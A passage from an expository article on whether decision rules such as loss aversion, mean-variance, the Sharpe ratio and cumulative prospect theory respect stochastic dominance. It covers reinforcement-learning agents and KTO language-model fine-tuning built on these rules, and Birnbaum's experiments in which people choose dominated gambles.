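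Kőszegi and Rabin give the condition η(λ − 1) > 1 for their own example. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove the general result for any increasing utility function. They set η = 1 and find that the rule respects dominance if and only if λ is between 0 and 2. They add that many applications use a λ of 2 or more. (A λ of exactly 2 is still safe.)

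The usual estimates of loss aversion can't be compared directly with this limit. From a fixed reference point, losing a dollar lowers utility by 1 + ηλ and winning one raises it by 1 + η. Experiments that measure how much more people mind a loss than they enjoy a gain estimate the ratio of these two numbers, not λ. When η = 1, a λ of 2 corresponds to a ratio of only 1.5. Kőszegi and Rabin note that if the ratio is 2 or more, the rule violates dominance whatever the value of η. The 1992 estimate of 2.25, read as this ratio, is therefore well outside the range in which the rule respects dominance.

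Delquié and Cillo (2006), in *Disappointment without prior expectation*, reached the formula before Kőszegi and Rabin by assuming that people compare their outcome with the other outcomes they could have had. The expected absolute difference has a much older name in statistics, Gini's mean difference. The choice-acclimating rule at Λ = 1 values a prospect at its mean minus half of this difference. Schechtman, Yitzhaki and Eubank, in *A test for second order stochastic dominance*, cite a 1982 result that this value is never lower for a prospect than for one it second-order dominates.

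### Whether refusing the ticket is a mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin accept that choosing a dominated prospect may seem counterintuitive, but they think the rule describes real reactions to risk. They cite a case discussed by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein, in which a small chance of release makes a prisoner worse off because it makes staying in prison harder to bear. They also cite experiments by Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu, who found that people sometimes valued a risky option below its worst possible outcome.

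David Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* points out that winning $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery may leave someone much happier than receiving $10,000 as the lowest prize.

If disappointment is actually painful, it can count as part of the outcome, as in Tarsney's reply from the first section, and the ticket then no longer dominates. The reply works better here than it did for regret, because the description of the outcome depends only on the chosen prospect, not on the other options. But it justifies refusing the ticket only if the disappointment is large enough to outweigh a free chance of $100. *An Endowment Effect for Risk* reports experiments in which people's attitudes to risk changed when their reference point changed from a certain amount to a random one. This supports the idea that expectations matter, but it doesn't show that they matter enough to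 justify refusing the ticket.

Kőszegi and Rabin's other evidence comes from insurance. They regard the preference for dominated prospects as an extreme form of the risk aversion people show when they choose low deductibles. In Justin Sydnor's data on homeowners, a policy with a $1,000 deductible cost about $600, and one with a $500 deductible cost about $100 more. With a 5% chance of a claim, the low deductible costs $75 more on average, yet most customers chose it.

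The linear rule can explain that choice, but only with a very large Λ. Half the expected difference between two draws is $47.50 for the high deductible and $23.75 for the low one, so Λ must be above 75/23.75, or about 3.2. At that value, a homeowner following the rule would also refuse a free two-in-three chance of any prize, which most homeowners probably wouldn't do. More likely, they overweight the 5% chance of a claim. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their model leaves out such weighting and will get some predictions about insurance wrong.

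Masatlioglu and Raymond object to the comparison with risk aversion. They prove that when λ is above 2, the rule consistently penalises spread only if utility is linear. For example, if λ = 2.25 and utility is the square root of the payoff, a 10% chance of $100 scores −0.125, while a 1% chance of $1,000 scores −0.075. The rule ranks the second prospect higher, even though it has the same average payoff and is more spread out. Both prospects score below the zero assigned to getting nothing for certain, so reducing the chance of winning can raise the score even when the prize is larger.

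Keeping λ between 1 and 2 avoids these problems, but it doesn't make the rule a good description of behaviour. Masatlioglu and Raymond note that w is then convex, which conflicts with much of the experimental evidence. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14. With linear utility, any loss-averse version of the rule gives this gamble a value of at most $5, and at λ = 2 the value is 25 cents.

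Kőszegi and Rabin also mention two reasons why people might still take the ticket. They may not foresee how disappointed they will be, and the pain of missing a prize may grow more slowly than the prize. The second reason can explain why people take tickets for large prizes, but not for small ones. Suppose η = 1 and λ = 2.25, and the gain-loss term counts a gain or loss of z dollars as log(z + 1), with losses then multiplied by λ. A 10% chance of $100 now scores about 9.5, but a 10% chance of 10 cents still scores slightly below zero.

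Masatlioglu and Raymond show that the safe range for λ depends on how sensitive people are to the smallest gains and losses. With the logarithm, the range is still 0 to 2. With a square root, which is infinitely steep at zero, only λ = 1 is safe, and at that value gains and losses cancel out, so the rule reduces to expected utility.

### Variance and the Sharpe ratio

If the gain-loss term uses squared differences, the choice-acclimating rule becomes

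V = E[X] − k × variance,

because the variance is half the expected squared difference between two draws. This is the trade-off behind Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of portfolio choice. Squaring makes large gains dangerous. At k = 0.02, a 10% chance of $10 scores 0.82 and a 10% chance of $100 scores −8.

A test that Masatlioglu and Raymond take from Chew, Epstein and Segal shows exactly where the rule violates dominance. It treats the score as an average over pairs of draws and checks whether raising one draw can lower a pair's score. Raising the higher draw by a dollar adds 50 cents to the pair's average but also widens the gap between the draws. Under the choice-acclimating rule, the wider gap always subtracts Λ × 50 cents. Under the variance rule, it subtracts k times the gap, which exceeds 50 cents once the gap is larger than 1/(2k). So at k = 0.02, the variance rule respects dominance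 only among payoffs that lie within $25 of each other. For payoffs from −$50 to $100, it respects dominance only if k is at most 1/300. If payoffs have no limit, it violates dominance for every positive k.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation makes the rule's rankings independent of the size of the stakes, but the rule still fails for rare gains. A chance p of winning g has an average payoff of pg and a standard deviation of g√(p(1 − p)), which is much larger than the average when p is small. If the multiple is 0.5, a gamble with less than a 20% chance of winning a prize, and otherwise no payoff, scores lower than getting nothing for certain.

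The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by the standard deviation, usually after subtracting the risk-free interest rate. Analysts routinely use it to evaluate portfolios, and the next section discusses agents trained on scores of this kind. It has the same weakness:

| Prospect | Mean | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%: −$1; 50%: $3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 50%: −$1; 40%: $3; 10%: $23 | 3 | 6.93 | 0.43 |

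The second prospect dominates the first because the only difference is an added 10% chance of $20 more. Its mean is three times as high, but its standard deviation is almost three and a half times as high, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation falls.

*The Hansen ratio in mean–variance portfolio theory* (2020) gives a three-state example in which an investment returns −1%, 1% or 2%, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If the top return rises from 2% to 11%, the investor is no worse off in any state and the average return rises from 1% to 4%, but the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0.8.

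*Safety Third* (2015) works out when a rare bonus lowers the ratio, but its formula for the variance omits a small term. With that term restored, an independent bonus larger than 2σ²/μ lowers the ratio of a prospect with mean μ and variance σ² if the bonus is improbable enough. For the first prospect in the table, any bonus above $8 can lower the ratio.

Conversely, an investor can raise the ratio by throwing money away. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (Zhitlukhin, 2018) gives the example of a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of 1. If the investor discards whatever part of the return exceeds the mean, the Sharpe ratio rises from 1 to about 1.03, but the average return falls by 40%.

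Zhitlukhin's solution is to score each prospect by the highest Sharpe ratio that its owner could reach by discarding part of the return. This monotone Sharpe ratio S is easy to calculate for a prospect that has a positive mean and can lose money:

1/(1 + S²) = the minimum, over all numbers c, of E[max(1 − cX, 0)²].

The first prospect in the table keeps its score of 0.50, and the second now scores 0.53, so the order is right. The best way to discard money from the second prospect is to cap its payoffs at about $5.86. Changing the $23 prize to $10 or $1,000 would therefore leave the score the same, so the repaired ratio respects dominance only in the weak sense.

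How often these failures matter depends on the prospects. Among normal distributions, one dominates another only if the two have the same standard deviation and different means, so the variance rule and the Sharpe ratio both rank the dominant one higher. Real portfolios are often close enough to normal for these rules to work well. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) describes a 1972 study of more than 900 portfolios, in which selecting by mean and variance gave similar results to selecting by second-order dominance. The main difference was that the mean-variance method kept some portfolios with a low mean and a low variance. The failures matter for lottery-like payoffs, which offer a small chance of a large gain.

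### How much an improvement can add to the penalty

A rule that subtracts a penalty from the mean respects dominance as long as no improvement adds more to the penalty than to the mean. The standard deviation fails this test because it counts deviations above the mean. In the table above, raising some of the $3 payoffs to $23 adds $2 to the mean and $4.93 to the standard deviation.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński study penalties that count only shortfalls below the mean. The absolute semideviation is the average shortfall, with outcomes above the mean counting as zero. The standard semideviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall, with the same treatment of outcomes above the mean. They prove that the mean minus c times either semideviation respects second-order dominance, and therefore first-order dominance, for any c between 0 and 1.

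The pairing result from the first section gives a short proof for first-order dominance. It lets us arrange the two prospects so that the dominating one is at least as good in every state. If their means differ by d, moving to the dominating prospect raises the mean by d and lowers no outcome, so no shortfall can grow by more than d. Neither semideviation can then grow by more than d, so the score can't fall when c is at most 1. In the Sharpe example, the mean rises from 1 to 3, while the absolute semideviation rises only from 1 to 2.

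The limit of 1 is exact. With two possible outcomes, the absolute semideviation equals half the expected difference between two draws, so at c = 1.25 the 10% chance of $100 again scores −1.25. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) extends the result to semideviations with higher powers, with the same kind of limit on the weight.

A rule that ignores deviations above the mean can still violate first-order stochastic dominance. This can happen if the penalty is the average squared shortfall, without the square root, because it grows faster than the payoffs. With a multiplier of 0.01, an even chance of $1,000 or nothing scores 500 − 1,250 = −750, while getting nothing for certain scores 0.

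Several rules in this section use the same formula, the mean minus Λ times the average shortfall below a reference point, but with different reference points. The table shows the value each rule gives to a 10% chance of $100 when Λ = 1.25.

| Reference point | Average shortfall | Score | Values of Λ, from zero up, that respect dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount, here $0 | 0 | 10 | all |
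| The prospect's own score | 4.2 | 4.7 | all |
| The prospect's mean | 9 | −1.25 | up to 1 |
| A second draw from the prospect | 9 | −1.25 | up to 1 |

The last row is the choice-acclimating rule. The row for the mean is a linear version of the disappointment theories that Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in the 1980s. It is the same as subtracting Λ times the absolute semideviation.

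A linear version of Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion uses the prospect's own score as the reference point. The score v satisfies v = E[X] − Λ × (average shortfall below v). If the outcomes improved and v fell, the mean would be higher and every shortfall below v would be smaller, so the formula would give a higher v, which is a contradiction. A reference point can therefore depend on the prospect without causing violations of dominance at any level of loss aversion. In Gul's theory, disappointment also lowers the reference point, which limits how much disappointment there can be.

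With a fixed reference point, an improvement can't increase any shortfall. The rule in the first row ranks prospects the same way as expected gains minus λ times expected losses, where λ = 1 + Λ. This is expected utility with a kink in the utility function at the reference point, and it respects dominance strictly for every positive λ. Penalising squared shortfalls from a fixed target also respects dominance. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński credit this finding to R. Burr Porter (1974) and a generalisation to Peter Fishburn (1977).

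The ratio of expected gains to expected losses also passes if its reference point is fixed. An improvement can only raise the expected gains or lower the expected losses, so the ratio never falls. With a reference point of zero, the first prospect in the Sharpe table has expected gains of $1.50 and expected losses of $0.50, a ratio of 3. The second has expected gains of $3.50 and the same expected losses, a ratio of 7. Ties are possible at the extremes, since a sure loss of $1 and a sure loss of $100 both have a ratio of zero. The ratio would be useless if the reference point were the mean, because expected gains and losses around the mean are always equal and every risky prospect would score 1.

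## Agents built to maximise a gain-loss rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy sets the probability of each action in each state, and training normally adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward. The total varies between runs, called episodes, so each policy produces a prospect whose outcomes are the possible totals.

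Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average total reward with the CPT score of the total reward's distribution. They wanted systems that serve people, such as traffic lights, to value outcomes as those people would. If the weighting functions are strictly increasing and the reference point stays fixed, the proof for CPT also covers total rewards, so a policy scores higher than another if its total rewards dominate the other's.

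In practice, the agent estimates the scores from episodes and often picks its actions partly at random. A dominated choice can therefore come from the objective, the estimate or the step that selects an action.

### Learning from sorted episodes

To estimate a CPT score, Prashanth and colleagues run n episodes, sort the totals and treat each one as having probability 1/n. The best total, if it is a gain, gets weight w+(1/n), the second best gets w+(2/n) − w+(1/n), and so on. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. If one episode in ten wins $100 and the rest pay nothing, the estimate is 100 × w+(0.1) = 18.6. (Here and below, value equals money and γ = 0.61 unless stated otherwise.)

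The formula printed in the 2015 paper mistakenly gives each gain the weight of the next larger gain and leaves out the best episode. It therefore scores these ten episodes at 0, the same as ten episodes with outcomes of 0. The error shrinks as n grows.

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation to improve a policy. The equation gives the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The CPT score of a total reward doesn't break down this way, so Prashanth and colleagues compare whole batches of episodes. At each update, their algorithm shifts every parameter of the policy slightly up or down at random and runs a batch, then applies the opposite shifts to the original parameters and runs another. It then moves the parameters towards the version with the higher estimated score.

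One experiment trained agents to control traffic lights in a simulated road network, counting a delay as a gain or a loss relative to the delay under lights with fixed timings. One version of the agent minimised the average delay, one used the 1992 value function with undistorted probabilities, and one used full cumulative prospect theory (CPT). After 200 updates and 100 test runs each, the CPT version had the highest CPT scores and the average-delay version the lowest. The training worked, but the experiment compared the versions only on CPT scores and did not test for dominance.

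Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more direct update. Standard policy-gradient methods make the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to its total reward. For CPT, Lepel and Barakat prove, a different credit has to replace the total. For a gain v, it is

credit(v) = ∫₀^v w+′(Pr(X > t)) dt,

where w+′ is the slope of w+ and X is the total reward under the current policy. Losses get a negative credit of the same form. If w+(p) = p, the slope is 1 and the credit is simply v.

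The best CPT policy may have to randomise. Suppose an agent can take either a 50% chance of $100, which scores 42.1, or a 1% chance of $1,000, which scores 55.3. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 0.5% chance of $1,000 and a 25% chance of $100, which scores 62.9 because the rule overweights small chances. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* proves that when rewards come only at the end, an optimal policy can ignore the past but may need to randomise. Lepel and Barakat show that when rewards build up along the way, the policy may also need to depend on the total so far.

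This kind of randomising doesn't conflict with dominance. If a policy gives some probability to a dominated option, moving that probability to the dominating option produces a better distribution of totals. With strictly increasing weighting functions and finitely many outcomes, this also raises the score, so a policy with the highest possible score gives the dominated option no probability.

### Faults in the objective

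If the rule itself ranks a dominated prospect higher, better estimates only make the agent choose that prospect more reliably.

The 1979 formula can violate first-order stochastic dominance because it weights each probability on its own, and Prashanth and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer CPT. Recent papers sometimes say "prospect theory" but use cumulative weights. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates games between AI players and human-like players that follow CPT. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan, Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies agents that share a goal but bear individual costs, such as robots travelling to a common meeting point. Its formula ranks rewards from worst to best and applies one increasing function to the probability of getting each reward or a worse one. This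 is a form of Quiggin's rule, so it respects dominance.

Their game model, however, ranks the possible values of a random quantity ξ, calculates one set of weights from that ranking, and uses those weights for every strategy. This matches Quiggin's rule only if a higher ξ never brings a lower reward. Suppose ξ is equally likely to be low or high, and the weights are 0.42 for low and 0.58 for high. A strategy that earns $100 when ξ is high and nothing otherwise scores 58. One that earns $110 when ξ is low and nothing otherwise scores about 46, although it dominates the first. The general definition of the reward allows such pairs.

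A second fault is the range allowed for the parameter of the 1992 function. Prashanth and colleagues, Lepel and Barakat, and Waldner and colleagues all let it lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the function is not always increasing when the parameter is below about 0.28. The traffic experiment and the games use 0.61 and 0.69, which avoid this problem.

If the agent can win either $100 or nothing, the credit formula gives a win a credit of 100 times the slope of w+ at the current chance of winning. At γ = 0.2, that slope is negative for any chance between about 0.1% and 33%, so each win makes the actions that led to it less likely. An agent that started with a 30% chance of winning would learn to win less often until its chance fell to about 0.1%.

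A programmer might instead fit a neural network as the weighting function. Unless it is constrained to increase, the network can match the data and still decrease between the data points. The fourth-degree polynomial that passes exactly through the 1992 weights for chances of 0, 1%, 50%, 99% and 100% also decreases between them, giving a 20% chance a weight of 0.68 and an 80% chance a weight of 0.06. Neural networks usually behave more smoothly than this.

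With a variance penalty or the Sharpe ratio, the problem also comes from the objective itself. Such objectives can be hard to optimise as well. Prashanth and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that finding the best policy by mean and variance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### Errors in the estimate

An agent with a sound objective can still misrank options because it has seen too few episodes. Suppose it samples a 60% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $100 ten times each. Any strictly increasing weighting function favours whichever option paid out more often in the sample, so the agent makes the same mistakes as one that compares averages. The 50% option pays out more often about 25% of the time, and the two tie another 16% of the time. With 100 samples each, the 50% option pays out more often about 7% of the time, and with 1,000 samples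 only a few times in a million.

Rare outcomes make CPT values harder to estimate than averages, because the usual weighting functions are very steep near zero. Prashanth and colleagues calculate how many episodes are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. Halving the permitted error multiplies that number by four if the weighting function's slope is bounded, and by almost ten for the 1992 function.

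The estimates are also biased. A 1% chance of $100 has a CPT score of 5.5, but estimates from ten episodes average only about 1.8, since most batches contain no win. This bias doesn't reverse the average ranking of a dominating and a dominated option if both get the same number of episodes, but it can if the numbers differ. The estimate for a 0.5% chance of $100 averages about 3.6 when the agent samples it 1,000 times, twice the average for the 1% chance sampled ten times. This matters for agents that explore, because they tend to sample the options they currently rate highest more often.

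In a simulation, if the programmer can generate both options' outcomes from the same random percentiles, the estimate can't rank the dominating option lower. That option does at least as well in every pair of episodes, so its sorted totals are at least as high at every position. Reusing the same random seed is not enough in a complex environment, because the two options may use the random numbers differently.

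When all the probabilities in the environment are known, sampling is unnecessary. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* gives an algorithm that finds the optimal CPT score to any chosen precision. If two scores are each calculated to within 0.01 and the results differ by more than 0.02, they are certain to be in the right order.

### Random selection

Many agents give every action some chance of being chosen, so they will sometimes take a dominated action even if they know the exact scores. The traffic-light agent uses a softmax, or Boltzmann, rule, which makes better-rated actions more likely but never excludes the others. Lepel and Barakat's theorem requires every action to have a positive probability. A multi-agent method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), which applies CPT at every learning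 step instead of to the total, uses quantal response, a model of noisy choice that also leaves every action possible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Waldner and colleagues, defecting pays exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so cooperating is a dominated choice. Nearly all pairs of players learned to defect in the one-off version. But one CPT learner, whose reference point was a running average of its opponent's payoffs, cooperated about 10% of the time against an opponent that always defected. This is far more often than its exploration can explain, and Waldner and colleagues say that the cause is unclear.

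The CPT objective can't explain the cooperation, since both actions share a reference point and defecting dominates. By the end of training, the learner still picked an action at random about 3% of the time, which accounts for cooperation in only 1% to 2% of rounds. It also randomised when the two actions' scores differed by less than 0.1, and in those cases it took the lower-scoring action almost half the time. But with the true payoffs, the scores would differ by about 1.8 or more. Most of the cooperation must therefore come from errors in the learner's estimated values, perhaps amplified by the rule for near-ties.

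### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply parts of prospect theory to language models. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) fine-tunes a model on outputs that carry a label of desirable or undesirable. For each output, it compares the model in training with a fixed reference model:

r = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model).

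r is positive if training has made the output more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the trained model's own outputs. A desirable output has the value λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)), and an undesirable one has the value λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Training raises the average value over the dataset by making desirable outputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

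KTO therefore keeps the reference point and the S-shaped value function. It leaves out probability weighting because, Ethayarajh and colleagues argue, people don't see the full range of outputs a model might produce. KTO can represent loss aversion through the weights λ_D and λ_U, but both are 1 by default. For most tasks, the recommended settings give desirable outputs between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

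On a test of school mathematics, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5, while one trained with direct preference optimization, a common method that learns from pairs of outputs, scored 40.0. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score to 49.5. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO.

Without a weighting function, KTO can't have the faults described above. But its gains and losses are changes in the logarithm of a probability, not good and bad results, and it averages over a fixed dataset, not over what the model would actually produce. Its objective can therefore favour a model with a dominated distribution of outputs. In this constructed example, a prompt has three possible outputs, and each appears once in the dataset:

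| | Reference model | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common desirable output | 49% | 70% | 60% |
| Rare desirable output | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Undesirable output | 50% | 29% | 35% |
| KTO loss (lower is better) | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.483 |

The losses use the default settings, with β = 0.1. If the two desirable outputs are equally good, P dominates Q, because it produces a desirable output 71% of the time and Q only 65%. Yet Q has the lower loss, because it makes the rare output five times as likely, and on a logarithmic scale this outweighs its higher chance of an undesirable output.

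In this example, a model can reach the lowest possible loss only by eliminating the undesirable output, so the conflict arises only when comparing imperfect models. But training usually ends with an imperfect model. Ethayarajh and colleagues measure win rates and benchmark scores, and don't test whether a lower loss always comes with a better distribution of outputs.

### Building monotonicity in

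The most direct safeguard against a faulty weighting function is to use a network that can only produce increasing functions. If every connection has a positive weight and every unit's output rises with its input, the network's output must rise with its input. To learn a bi-weighting function ω(p, q), the programmer can feed in p and −q, so that the output rises in p and falls in q. The programmer must then rescale the output so that ω has the right values at the three corners of the triangle.

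A popular kind of neural network unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. With positive connections, such units can only produce convex functions, so they can't reproduce the usual weighting function, which is steepest near 0 and near 1. S-shaped units avoid this limitation. Units with flat stretches can also create ties, so they may guarantee only weak respect for dominance.

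Models based on the Choquet integral, which learn a weight for each event or pair of events, can have similar constraints. With ten states, an ordinary capacity needs 5,120 constraints and a bi-capacity needs 393,660. Most datasets contain no information about most of these events, so the constraints keep the weights correctly ordered but don't determine their values. On their own, the constraints guarantee only statewise dominance.

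Neither kind of model corrects sampling errors or random selection.

### Filtering out dominated options

A filter that removes dominated options before the agent chooses can help if the agent selects randomly, as a softmax agent does, because the agent can't pick an option that has been removed. But if the filter is meant to correct a faulty objective, it can produce the same preference cycles as Kahneman and Tversky's editing stage.

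The filter also needs accurate distributions. In the example with ten samples each, a filter that treated the sample frequencies as exact would delete the 60% chance of $100 a quarter of the time and keep the 50% chance instead. A more cautious filter could delete an option only when the difference is larger than the likely error. With 1,000 samples, a standard bound puts the whole of each estimated distribution within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. That is accurate enough to detect a gap of 10 points but not one of 5.

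Even a perfect filter doesn't make random selection safe. Consider three options:

- X pays $100 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing.
- Y pays $40 for certain.
- Z pays $100 with probability 0.3, $40 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing.

None of X, Y and Z dominates another, so the filter keeps all three. But an agent that tosses a coin between X and Y has a 25% chance of $100 and a 75% chance of at least $40. Z raises those chances to 30% and 80%, so it dominates the coin toss. An agent that scores its whole policy with a strictly increasing rule would score Z above the coin toss. A softmax agent scores each option separately, so it would not make that comparison.

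### Testing the agent

A test of the objective has to include mixed prospects, since a faulty joint weighting can rank every pure gain and every pure loss correctly. For a bi-weighting function ω, the programmer can take every pair (p, q) in whole percentages and check how ω changes when either probability rises by one point, which takes 10,100 comparisons. If ω never moves in the wrong direction, the rule weakly respects dominance for all prospects whose probabilities are whole percentages. It could still violate dominance for other prospects, because ω could move in the wrong direction between the points checked.

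Testing the finished agent also catches errors in estimation and selection. The tester can improve one outcome of a prospect and count how often the agent chooses the original over the improved version. Repeating the test with exact scores, and then with random selection switched off, shows which step causes the errors.

In tasks with several steps, the test must compare total rewards, because an action that looks worse at first may lead to better outcomes later. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies agents that maximise expected reward, without weighting gains or losses, in environments where reaching zero means permanent ruin. In one environment, a safe action always adds 1, while a risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but the optimal agent chooses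 the safe one whenever a single loss could ruin it. Further from ruin, a loss lowers the agent's expected future reward about 2.23 times as much as a win raises it, close to the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 in the 1992 value function. An observer who saw only the immediate rewards might conclude that the agent followed a gain-loss rule.

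## Agents that learn from human choices, and language models

An AI agent can also learn its decision rule from people. A programmer may fit a model to recorded choices, and a language model learns from text that people wrote. Either way, the agent may pick up human mistakes. People rarely choose a dominated option when the dominance is easy to see, but the psychologist Michael Birnbaum found a way to construct pairs of gambles in which most people choose the dominated one.

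### Birnbaum's recipe

Start with a gamble that pays $96 with probability 0.9 and $12 with probability 0.1.

- To improve it slightly, split the lower branch and pay $14 instead of $12 on half of it. The result, G+, has a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12.
- To worsen it slightly, split the upper branch and pay $90 instead of $96 on a small part of it. The result, G−, has an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12.

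G+ dominates the original gamble, which dominates G−, so G+ dominates G−. But two of the three prizes listed for G− are large, while two of the three listed for G+ are small.

Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, gave 100 undergraduates four such pairs, scattered among 130 other choices.

| G+ (dominating) | G− (dominated) | Share choosing G− |
|---|---|---|
| 90%: $96; 5%: $14; 5%: $12 | 85%: $96; 5%: $90; 10%: $12 | 73% |
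| 88%: $97; 6%: $5; 6%: $3 | 84%: $97; 4%: $92; 12%: $3 | 61% |
| 95%: $99; 3%: $8; 2%: $6 | 92%: $99; 3%: $91; 5%: $6 | 73% |
| 98%: $95; 1%: $7; 1%: $4 | 96%: $95; 2%: $89; 2%: $4 | 73% |

Overall, the students chose the dominated gamble 70% of the time. Guessing can't explain this, because if every student had tossed a coin for each choice, about six would have chosen the dominated gamble all four times, but 41 did. The students weren't generally careless either. In 12 other choices, the dominance was easy to see because the gambles differed only in one prize or in the chance of the better prize, and the students chose the dominated gamble only 4% of the time.

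The mistake costs little, since G+ pays only 15 to 40 cents more than G− on average. But when the students were asked what they would pay to get their preferred gamble instead of the other one, they offered an average of $7.98 more for the dominated gambles.

Most choices between gambles are not like this. Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, counted dominated choices among 140 students doing standard tasks that measure attitudes to risk. In some tasks, the students divided a budget between two securities, each of which paid out in a different one of two states. If the states are equally likely, buying more of the more expensive security is a dominated choice, because swapping the two quantities would give the same chance of each payout for less money. The students made dominated choices about 10% of the time and major violations about 1% of the time. Many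 of the other violations came from clicking slightly off the intended point on a screen.

Even so, such errors can matter more for a theory of choice than the patterns the theory was designed to explain. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility on each participant separately. CPT and similar theories give up one of these axioms, independence, which requires that mixing each of two prospects with the same third prospect never changes which is preferred. For the vast majority of participants, departures from independence were small compared with departures from dominance, from a consistent ordering, or from both.

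### Teaching people to see the dominance

The dominance becomes easier to see if both gambles are split until their branches have matching probabilities:

| Chance | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| G− | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

Now G+ is at least as good in every column. In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) tested whether people who had learned to make this conversion would stop choosing G−. The three researchers disagreed beforehand about whether the training would work.

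For their first experiment, they recruited 1,309 people online and analysed data from 1,072 of them. The gambles appeared as rows of lottery tickets, with a prize printed on each ticket. When the display merged tickets with equal prizes, 68% chose G−. When it showed the split form, 18% did. For training, participants switched between the two forms at least six times, while lines on the screen marked where the branches divided, and also compared the gambles ticket by ticket. Afterwards, 166 of the 687 trained participants had moved from the dominated gamble to the dominating one and 92 had moved the other way, a net improvement of 11 percentage points.

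A second experiment, with 1,998 people, looked for reasons why the effect was so small.

| Group | Chose G− before | Chose G− after |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause, no training | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| Training | 69.7% | 59.2% |
| Training, plus a question about which gamble was likelier to give a better outcome | 77.2% | 61.3% |
| The same, with "indifferent" as a possible answer | 73.6% | 53.4% |

The pause had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the training and not from practice. Only 17 of 401 people said they were indifferent when given that option, so few had been choosing G− for lack of it. Another group was trained before making any choice, and its rate of violations was not significantly lower. So people were not simply sticking to their earlier answers.

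Participants answered the same questions twice so that slips could be separated from real preferences. If someone slips with probability e each time, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), whatever they prefer, so e can be estimated from the share of changed answers. In the untrained group, the estimated slip rate on the first pair was 14%, and an estimated 72% of people truly preferred G−. Only 66% chose it because slips pull the observed share towards one half. With training, the estimated share of true violators was 63%.

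Most people who chose G− also said that it was more likely to give a better outcome. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues conclude that people don't violate dominance knowingly. That is plausible, but some participants may have taken the question to mean "which is better overall?" On a different pair, where the gamble with the higher average payoff was not the one more likely to do better, only about half answered correctly before training, and fewer did afterwards. A comparison between G+ and its split form gives better evidence of confusion. The two are the same gamble, but before training 67% of participants did not say they were indifferent between them.

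Education seems to reduce violations more than a few minutes of training does. In Birnbaum's earlier surveys, the violation rate was about 70% among high-school graduates, 60% among people with bachelor's degrees and 50% among those with PhDs. Among PhDs who had read about decision making, it was 42%. These are correlations, so people who get PhDs may have been less likely to violate dominance to begin with.

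### Why increasing weights cannot reproduce the choices

All the prizes in the recipe are gains, so bipolar CPT gives the same scores as CPT with w(p) = ω(p, 0). Under either rule, the difference between the scores of the first pair is

V(G+) − V(G−) = [u(14) − u(12)] × [w(0.95) − w(0.9)] + [u(96) − u(90)] × [w(0.9) − w(0.85)].

If w is increasing, both terms are positive, and G+ must score higher. With the 1992 weighting function and value equal to money, the difference is 51 cents.

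A function that decreased somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95 could reverse the ranking, but it would also rank a smaller chance of a prize above a larger chance of the same prize, a mistake the students rarely made. It would favour G− in the split form too, where only 18% of people chose it. Any rule that depends only on the probability of each payoff, including CPT, gives a gamble the same score however its branches are listed, so no set of parameters can explain a swing from 68% to 18%.

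Configural weighting models, such as the TAX model that Birnbaum and Bahra applied to mixed gambles, can explain it because they score the list of branches. Birnbaum used an early version to predict the violations before anyone had tested them. For three branches, TAX calculates the score as follows:

- Each branch starts with a weight of p^0.7, where p is its probability.
- Each branch then gives a quarter of its starting weight to every branch with a lower prize.
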